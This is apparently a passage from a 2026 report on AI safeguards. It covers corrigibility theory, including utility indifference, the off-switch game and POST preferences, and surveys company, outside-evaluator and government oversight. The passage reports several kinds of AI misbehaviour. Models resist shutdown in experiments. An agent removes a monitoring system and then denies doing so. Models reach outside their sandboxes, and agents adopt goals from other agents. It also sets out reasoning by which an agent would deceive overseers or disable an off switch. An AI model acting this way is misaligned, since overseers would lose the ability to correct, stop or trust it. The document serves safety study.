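A single company can build a stop mechanism for its own use fairly quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* announced the company's stop system four months after the July attack. Engineers may have started before the attack, so four months is a rough guide. The system does not cover models that customers use. Extending reliable stops to those models, at several companies and on the cloud services they rent, could plausibly take another year and would not stop stolen copies.

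Writing an if-then commitment is also quicker than building the safeguards it calls for. OpenAI's framework was 32 months old when Astra appeared to reach the Critical level, yet the company still had to pause work while it upgraded its research environments. Help Net Security reports that the upgrades needed substantial engineering and caused significant delays. In terms of the first timing condition, the safeguards were not ready when OpenAI needed them, and it used the pause to finish them. OpenAI could accept the pause in August because the remaining work took weeks and it could still compete afterwards.

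A pause would set a developer back further during a takeoff. If AI progressed k times faster than it does now, a developer that paused for D days would miss kD days of progress at the present rate. If k were 10, an 11-day pause would put it 110 days behind any rival that continued. AI agents could do more of the repair and testing, as they did in September, which might shorten the pause. People would still have to decide whether the results justified a restart, under much more pressure than OpenAI faced in 2026.

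## Corrigibility, or whether a flawed AI accepts correction

Developers can usually stop and retrain a model whether or not it cooperates, because it runs on computers they control. That may change if AI systems become able to disable a shutdown mechanism, mislead the people in charge or copy themselves elsewhere. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though it would normally have a reason to resist. They wanted to build this property into AI systems because people might be unable to force a correction on a very capable system that resisted.

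### Why an agent would resist change

Suppose a company wants an AI to solve its customers' problems, but the AI ends up with the goal of closing as many complaints as possible. It closes 1,000 a day, many of them without solving anything. The company plans to retrain it to solve more problems, which would reduce the number it closes to 600 a day. Shutting it down would reduce that number to zero. An agent that does whatever best serves its present goal therefore has a reason to prevent both.

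The AI has a reason to resist correction because, as Soares and colleagues point out, the intended goal does badly when judged by the AI's current goal. This is true even if the AI doesn't fear death and understands the company correctly. The argument also applies to goals unrelated to complaints, since an agent can usually achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running and keeps pursuing it.

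The makers could add a penalty for deceiving people or blocking the off switch. Soares and colleagues think the agent would keep its motive for doing these things, so it would still have a reason to look for ways to influence its makers that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element.

The argument has gaps as a prediction about real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, observes that an AI may have many goals, one of which may be respecting what people want. Staying switched on could serve one goal and damage the others. Some researchers have proved theorems showing that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, but developers do not pick goals at random, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's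 values is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave.

These objections are persuasive against the claim that nearly every advanced AI would fight a shutdown. They are less reassuring about an AI with a value-loading error, because respect for people's wishes may be one of the values that failed to load. Much depends on which values the error affects. A model that slightly favours its developer's products might readily accept retraining, but the complaint-closing AI has only one goal, and retraining would interfere with that goal.

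### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues set four conditions for a corrigible AI. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its makers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It must tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

To study the problem mathematically, they reduced it to an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should:

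1. shut down if somebody presses the button;
2. have no reason to prevent anyone from pressing it;
3. have no reason to press it or get somebody else to;
4. build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The first requirement is easy to meet alone. The designers give the agent one score, U_N, for its normal work and another, U_S, for shutting down, and U_S replaces U_N when somebody presses the button. But the agent can compare the two. Suppose it expects 100 points from carrying on and 30 from shutting down, with a 50% chance that somebody presses the button. Its expected score is 65. If it could prevent the press with effort that lowers its score by 5 points, its expected score would be 95, so it would prevent the press. Raising the reward for shutting down to 150 reverses the problem, because the agent now gains by getting itself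 shut down.

Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference makes the two outcomes equally attractive. It adds a correction to the shutdown score, which depends on the action a that the agent takes before anyone decides whether to press the button:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a],

where E means the expected value. In the example the correction is 100 − 30 = 70, so the agent expects 100 points whether or not somebody presses the button. If it spends 5 points on keeping people away from the button, it expects 95 in both cases, so it no longer has a reason to interfere. And if somebody does press the button, the agent still shuts down, because nothing it does afterwards can change the correction.

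As a side effect, the correction makes the agent stop caring whether a shutdown would work. For example, suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines, and making them obey shutdown commands takes 1 point of effort. If it leaves this feature out, it expects 101 points from its normal work. A shutdown would then be a disaster worth −1,000 points, because the machines would keep going. But the correction rises to 101 + 1,000 = 1,101, so the agent still expects 101 points if somebody presses the button. It therefore leaves the feature out to save the 1 point, which violates the fourth requirement.

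The agent also plans as though nobody will ever press the button, which leads to a kind of wishful thinking. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 points on average, but the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then mean the coin had landed heads. Since the agent assumes the button stays unpressed, it values this plan at 10 points and builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might arrange to do something destructive after every bad outcome to get people to press it.

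Causal indifference, a later version reviewed in *Human Control* (2023), fixes some of these problems by giving the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown instructions and to avoid building other agents that would ignore them. It still gives the agent no reason to keep the person in charge properly informed. This is a serious omission when a value-loading error is hidden, because people who don't know about the error won't press the shutdown button.

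### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give the AI a positive reason to accept shutdown. Their AI tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. When it considers an action, it can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the AI thinks an action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows which value is correct, the AI can defer to them, and they will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This is the best option, so the AI leaves the off switch alone, even though it has no special shutdown code and faces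 no penalty for disobeying.

This reason weakens as the AI becomes more confident or the person less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler does not. The next table shows each option from the AI's point of view.

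| Option | AI 60% sure the action is good | AI 99% sure | AI with a sign error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | −2 | 9.7 | 14 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 6 | 9.9 | 14 |
| Defer to a person who errs 5% of the time | 5.3 | 9.4 | 13.3 |

At 60% confidence, the AI would defer even to a person who was wrong 40% of the time. At 99%, it would override anyone who was wrong more than about 2% of the time. This is sensible if the confidence is justified. During a takeoff, though, AI systems would probably become more confident and judge more human decisions to be mistaken, so this reason to defer would weaken when it was most important.

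Deference can also fail when neither side makes mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that if the AI and the person each see only part of the situation, the AI may have a reason to disable the switch even if the person is perfectly rational. An agent that has worked alone for hours will usually know things its operator doesn't.

#### Carey's objection

The last column of the table shows a worse problem, in which a programming error makes the AI count the harmful outcome as +20 instead of −20. It values the action at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, when the true value is −2. Since it thinks both outcomes are good, it expects a sensible person to allow the action every time. It therefore sees no benefit in deferring, and any chance of human error makes deferring look worse than going ahead. If the person orders a shutdown, the AI concludes that the person has made a mistake.

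*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this objection with a slightly different game. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory that includes the off-switch game.) In Carey's game, the AI has a 10% chance of a sign error, and the error matters in half of those cases. When it matters, the person loses 50 points whatever they order, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The most they can gain otherwise is 2, so it would be better not to use the AI at all. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because a faulty AI ignores it.

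The AI defers because it believes that people's decisions are good evidence about what is valuable. The central difficulty for secondary safeguards is that a value-loading error can corrupt this belief along with the AI's other values, so the AI may ignore the off switch when people most need it.

Carey found that the person could again gain overall if the programmers hard-coded the AI to shut down on command, bypassing its judgement. But the losses returned if the AI could avoid the situations in which the command worked. He concluded that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, ideally one small, verified module instead of the AI's whole model of human values. OpenAI's Control Room, which cuts off a model's output from outside, is similar, and it has the limit Carey identified because it works only on models that cannot get round it.

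Thorstad would reply that the objection holds only if the error is very large. When a person urgently asks an AI to stop, the request is strong evidence that continuing would be catastrophic. An AI would continue only if it were badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. He compares an AI with smaller errors to his dog, which does not always do what he wants but will not eat him. His reply seems right for small errors. But the complaint-closing AI is indifferent to human preferences, and nobody can say in advance how large the error in a future system will be.

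### Preferences that leave out the time of shutdown

Utility indifference tries to make an agent value shutdown and continued operation equally, but any slight improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it prefers neither, even when one of them improves.

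People sometimes have preferences like this. Someone might be unable to choose between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still be unable to choose after the Paris employer offers another €100 a year. If they had valued the two jobs exactly equally, the extra €100 would have made them prefer the Paris job.

Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is roughly the agent's whole working life until shutdown. The agent prefers the trajectory with better results when both are the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however much better one becomes. Here, preferring an option means choosing it reliably, and lacking a preference means choosing at random.

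Suppose an agent could do 10 units of work if it is shut down tonight, or 100 if it runs until next week, and the two are equally likely. It could give up 1 unit of work to guarantee that it runs until next week. An ordinary agent resists shutdown because a certain 99 units is better than an average of 55. Thornley's agent ignores how resisting affects the length of time it runs, and compares the results for each length separately. Resisting would leave it with 9 units instead of 10 if it were shut down tonight, and 99 instead of 100 if it ran until next week, so it has no reason to resist.

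This holds whatever the agent's goal is, as long as it doesn't value resistance for its own sake and resisting has some downside for it. A POST agent with entirely the wrong goal should still let people shut it down, as a secondary safeguard requires. Thornley also thinks POST would be easier to train than either perfect values or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown, because it doesn't depend on the details of what people want.

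#### Tests of the proposal

To train an agent this way, researchers reduce its reward each time it repeats a length, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. The agent does best by choosing a length at random and working as well as possible within it. *towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports a test of this training on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In 500 new problems, the models could raise their expected score by making an early shutdown less likely, but only by accepting a lower score for each possible length.

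| | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Problems where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen, after training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama, after training | 23% | 0% |

These results are encouraging for a method that had previously worked only in very simple agents. But they fall far short of what a safeguard would need, because a model that interferes with its shutdown 30% of the time is not under control. When influencing shutdown carried no penalty, the Qwen model was nearly indifferent about whether to do so and would often do it. The test also used multiple-choice problems about points, which are very different from the work an agent does on a company's computers.

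#### The price of neutrality

Some critics doubt that incomplete preferences are stable. According to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such preferences lead agents to follow plans that are worse than another available plan whatever happens. The post denies this. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid bad sequences of choices by making a plan and keeping to it, which looks adequate if training can instil the habit.

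A more serious objection is that an agent neutral about when it is shut down may act recklessly, because the threat of shutdown does not deter it. Thornley imagines an agent that can earn $1 for its user by legal work or steal $2. The chance of an early shutdown is 99% if it steals and 1% if it works, and if it survives, it earns another $100. Working yields $100 on average and stealing yields $3, but the agent steals because stealing yields $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that the damage is limited, because the agent makes a choice people dislike and then lets them turn it off. This reply is good for theft but poor when that choice does irreversible harm.

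Thorstad objects that a fully neutral agent would choose a short life half the time even if it could achieve far more by running longer, and that the resulting loss in performance has no upper limit. Developers who are competing closely would be reluctant to accept that loss. It may be smaller in practice, since Thornley shows that neutral agents can still make long-term investments when they are likely to keep running. Utility indifference also failed to prevent agents from creating other agents that resist shutdown. A comment under the report of the language-model test concedes that POST alone does not guarantee that an agent will avoid this, although it argues that such attempts would be easy to notice.

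### Other recent proposals

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version of itself. The AI predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could also prevent changes to its goal at no cost. It then chooses the action with the highest prediction, without planning for later rewards. Because every prediction already assumes free protection from change, preventing a change adds nothing to the predicted reward. Hudson reports that the method loses no performance and that it produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid-based games and in language models prompted to use it. The main doubt is whether training would instil this goal rather than another that looks the same in training. The language-model tests don't resolve that doubt, because they supplied the goal in the prompt, whereas a value-loading error is a failure to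 take up the intended goal in the first place.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) ranks obeying an order to shut down above any amount of useful work. The ranking has to depend on context, because the person wants a shutdown only when they ask for one, and the paper acknowledges that this would be hard for a system to learn from data about people's preferences. Soares and colleagues warned of another problem with absolute priorities, which is that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

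Another option is to make shutdown the AI's main goal. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argues that this would act as a tripwire, because an AI that worked out how to escape human control would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. The standard objection, which goes back to Soares and colleagues, is that the AI might manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down. Goldstein considers this less serious than it sounds, because it would depend on the AI having no easier way to get shut down.

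All of these proposals describe a motive that would make correction safe, but developers still have to load that motive into the AI. Thornley's proposal is the closest to a training method, so it is currently the most useful, though its results are modest.

### What current models do when told to stop

Much of the direct evidence comes from an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad summarises. They gave 13 leading models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it answered further problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

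Resistance depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task reduced the figure to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced it to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind later found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained exactly how to comply or gave the reason for the shutdown.

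Thorstad takes this as weak evidence that models tend to resist when it matters. The models had a task to finish, nobody had told them at first that stopping was more important, and continuing would cause no harm. Over-eagerness explains the results better than a wish to survive. Most of the 13 models rarely resisted, and the leading models in the experiment date from 2025 and have since been replaced by their developers.

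For people who have to stop a system, though, the motive may matter less than the failure rate. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack had a 2% chance of ignoring an order to stop, about 14 would carry on. For a 95% chance that all 700 stopped, each agent's chance of ignoring the order would have to be below about 1 in 14,000, assuming they behaved independently. Developers would need around 41,000 tests without a refusal to be reasonably confident of such a rate. Copies of one model facing the same order probably would not behave independently, so it is more likely that nearly all of them would stop or that a large group would not. Either way, relying on the agents' consent is unwise when an external stop is available.

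Failing to stay within authorised scope has been the bigger problem in use, and progress has been mixed. Anthropic's later models reached outside their test sandbox much less often than Mythos 5.1, but OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did not reliably stay within its scope. A model can pass every shutdown test and still not be corrigible. The OpenAI agent that removed a monitoring system in October, and then denied having done so, was not resisting a shutdown, but it broke two of the four conditions that Soares and colleagues set by deceiving its user and weakening people's ability to correct it.

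### Training a model to defer

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, names three practical approaches. Developers can train a model explicitly to accept shutdown and correction, have it defer to a person when it is uncertain, and restrict abilities it could use against its overseers. The first works like other training. Developers put the model in situations where a person with the right authority interrupts or corrects it, reward it for complying, and then test it in new situations.

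The survey distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. According to the survey, designing agents that are corrigible but not submissive is an unsolved problem. Anyone could sabotage a submissive agent by telling it to stop, or corrupt it by changing it. But if the model has to judge who has authority, that judgement is another value that can be loaded wrongly. During the July attack, some agents adopted goals from other agents that had no authority over them.

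Thornley gives four reasons why training an AI not to resist correction may fail. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, the model may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, nobody can reliably check which lesson it learned, and the model might begin to work against its developers partway through training. The original values could have gone wrong in the same ways, so the values and the safeguard could both fail from the same cause.

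The second reason is that if stop orders in training usually arrive when little is at stake, "stop when told" and "stop when told, unless the task is important" earn almost the same reward, as getting the coin and going right did in CoinRun. Developers can add cases in which stopping would disrupt an important task, but they cannot safely add a real case in which the model could ignore the order and get away with it, and the model may recognise a simulated one as a test.

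### Why corrigibility has to come first

A developer can add trained deference to one model quickly. The training in the POST experiment took one pass through 2,048 prompts, with 32 attempts at each. OpenAI took perhaps two months to repair its long-horizon model, partly through extra training. A reasonable estimate for a company that already trains models of this kind is a few weeks to a few months. The work needs no new hardware or laws, so all the leading companies could probably do it within a year, though they would have to repeat it for each new model. As with audits, they would have to wait much longer to learn whether it had worked.

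A general theory of corrigibility was still an open problem at the end of 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the first version of the paper by Soares and colleagues on 18 October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014), and nine years later *Absolutist AI* (2023) described corrigibility research as having reached "something of an impasse". A crude rule is that a problem that has been open for 12 years has a 12/(12 + T) chance of staying open for another T years, which gives about an 8% chance of a solution within one year and 20% within three. The true chances are probably higher, because more people now work on the problem and AI systems may soon help. Even so, it would be unwise to plan on having the theory in time for a takeoff that starts soon.

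Without a theory, trained deference would have to hold for systems far more capable than those people tested it on. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examines why a superintelligent agent would accept limits that it could overcome. The agent might value accepting them, but only if people had already solved the problem of giving it the right values. Its design might make the limits impossible to get around, but nobody has demonstrated such a design at that level of ability. The paper also leaves open the possibility that an agent might reason its way to accepting correction because it sees the benefit of keeping people's trust, which would be welcome, but people can't plan when that would happen.

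Corrigibility also has an earlier deadline than other safeguards. A company could finish a better monitor or a new audit method partway through a takeoff, as long as it could still correct its models. But it could not count on adding corrigibility to a model that already resisted correction, because the model would resist that change too. Hudson notes that this problem can begin during training, when many partly learned goals already give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to them. Developers therefore have to instil deference while a model is still too weak to interfere.

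Corrigibility would also give developers more time to finish other safeguards. Suppose an AI becomes able to resist its operators 6 months into an 18-month takeoff. If it is not corrigible, they can reliably correct it only during those 6 months, and a safeguard that needs another 9 months of work comes too late. If it is corrigible, they can still finish the safeguard and use it. Each new generation of AI would have to be corrigible too, including any built by AI systems, which is why Soares and colleagues included other agents in their requirements.

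## Oversight by companies, outside evaluators and governments

Monitors and audits can reveal problems with a model, but someone must then have the authority and the will to stop it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop or limit the action while this can still change the outcome. The definition also requires that these people be accountable for failing to act. Someone who can only warn, audit or publish therefore does not have control in this sense.

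AI companies can see the most of how their models are developed and have the most power to halt that work, but they have the strongest reasons to continue. Outside evaluators gained much better access in autumn 2026 but still cannot halt a model's development or release. Governments are slowly gaining legal powers, mostly over models on the market rather than models in training.

### Inside the companies

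A company's own staff can inspect its training data, logs and unreleased models, and its managers can order an end to a training run. A company can quickly set up a committee to give that order, because it needs no outside consent. OpenAI formed a safety and security committee in May 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Less than four months later, in September, Altman left the committee, and it became an independent board committee with the power to delay a release.

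Making sure that a committee will use its power is harder, since the company may lose money and fall behind its rivals whenever the members say no. OpenAI's pauses and its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra show that companies sometimes stop, but an outsider can't tell whether a committee insisted or the managers would have stopped anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company that claims somebody can say no should publish that person's name, the date the arrangement began, and a number that others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. They say it should also show that somebody has used the power to stop or tested it under independent observation, or admit that nobody has.

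Junior staff need protection to raise the alarm. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to outsiders, whether or not OpenAI was justified.

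#### Safety cases

A safety case breaks its main claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, into smaller claims with evidence for each, so that a critic can see which one fails. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require this kind of documentation before a training run continues, whereas a system card usually describes a finished model that the developer wants to release.

The claims that Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, give an idea of what a safety case about a model's values has to establish:

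- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- The model has not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about detection, since a clean record of internal use is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. The argument also becomes less certain with each additional claim it requires. If the conclusion requires all four claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%.

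Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. She argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Safety cases would help with the first problem by putting the claims in writing, but they would not supply the missing methods.

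By 16 November, seven weeks after its proposal, OpenAI had safety case documentation that it was willing to show an outside assessor. A company can therefore produce the documents in weeks or months, but the evidence that would make them convincing depends on audit methods that may take years to mature.

Somebody must also be able to reject a bad safety case. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in July 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write safety cases, under rules that came into force in 1993. After November 1995, no existing platform could operate unless the regulator had accepted its case. No regulator has that power over OpenAI's safety cases. Outside assessors may read some of them, but the company decides whether the argument is good enough for it to continue.

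### Outside evaluators

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For most of the three years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, evaluators mainly tested models or commented on documents companies had written. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

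Outside evaluators gained better access in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments (copies running without permission) but could not make them very hard to remove.

That summer METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for a pilot review of its monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose laptops and other devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, 72 days after the review ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had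 removed.

#### From a promise to signed agreements

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed his company to giving such evaluators permanent access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The companies then had to agree on terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. OpenAI published its own principles for assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before the findings became public.

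The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator with employee-level access to several companies would be an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR 33 days after Amodei's call. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire 65 days after the call. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, which is one of the more extensive there.

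| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly equivalent to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
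| Company's control over publication | Narrowly defined redactions, but no veto over findings on risks, incidents or practices | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator's reply to redactions | Can question them publicly | Can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo's assessors also cannot publish something they learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

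OpenAI's other agreements are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

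These investigations are useful, and Apollo's addresses the treacherous turn quite directly. But as Mowshowitz observes, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Finding a wrong value in a model would not show the public whether the company had ignored earlier warnings about it.

#### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Companies choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, and a stronger one if the company also pays it. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator within days of Amodei's call. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two firms already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded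 evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. In a report cited by NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations, where most people who understand frontier models have worked with people who build them.

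Much of the criticism in November concerned the gap between Altman's promise and OpenAI's terms. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's approval, Apollo's assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, had asked colleagues why assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them much more.

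Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve individual members of the assessment teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The article notes that the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and six in the end.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ, but not why they fall short of a promise OpenAI's chief executive made two months earlier. Requiring permission before a frank conversation is especially damaging, because an employee who knows about a hidden fault may be the only person who can tell an evaluator where to look.

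#### What better access achieved at Anthropic

METR had been working at Anthropic for a month when Amodei made his call. It was studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, in a project that ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

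Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster. This is a good reason to hide research methods, but it would be a weaker reason to hide evidence that a model had the wrong goal, because other developers might need that evidence to find the same fault in their own models.

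Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, later wrote that on her reading Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Neither judgement obliges Anthropic to act, because the company decides when it has crossed its own thresholds.

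METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it covered. Anthropic publishes a new system card about every five weeks, so it would have described roughly three more models in that time.

#### Skilled staff take longer to find than office space

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives six people the equipment and access they need, but six is too few to examine everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs compares them with the teams of resident examiners assigned to large banks. He expects the six to spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents.

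Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that METR used about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, to study one question. Six people could do that much work in about 4.6 weeks if it divided evenly, so they could answer about one question of that size for each new Anthropic model. If a takeoff brought a new model every half-week, answering just one such question per model would take 55 people.

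Evaluators who test models before release have even less time. The biosecurity group SecureBio had four business days to assess GPT-6 Astra, although a standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that at least 20 are often needed. Companies can fix this by giving evaluators the model earlier.

Experienced evaluators take time to develop. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) shows that, within a year and a half, a new organisation could recruit researchers, develop tests for deception and examine an OpenAI model before its release. Apollo needed almost two more years to get a team inside OpenAI. The leading developers might all have competent embedded evaluators within another one or two years, if they want them. None of the agreements at Anthropic or OpenAI lets an evaluator stop a training run.

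### Governments

Governments can compel companies to do things they would not choose to do, but passing a law usually takes longer than signing an agreement. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots use. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not fine the developers of these models until August 2026.

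The Commission can also test a general-purpose model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. This is one of the strongest powers any government has to stop an AI model, but it applies to models on the European market. It largely does not cover models that a company uses only for its own research, as OpenAI was doing with the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. According to NPR, the Act recommends outside evaluation of the largest models but does not require it.

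New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and the governor signed it that December. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the state can fine those that do not. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring outside audits, but not until 2028.

Britain began by building expertise rather than passing laws. In April 2023, the government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, and that November it turned the taskforce into what is now the AI Security Institute. The institute had published its first test results for leading models by May 2024. It now examines some models before release, but only with their developers' consent, and it cannot order a developer to stop.

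| Body or law | Proposal | Formal start | Working tests, duties or powers | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 | November 2023 | First published tests, May 2024 | 13 months |
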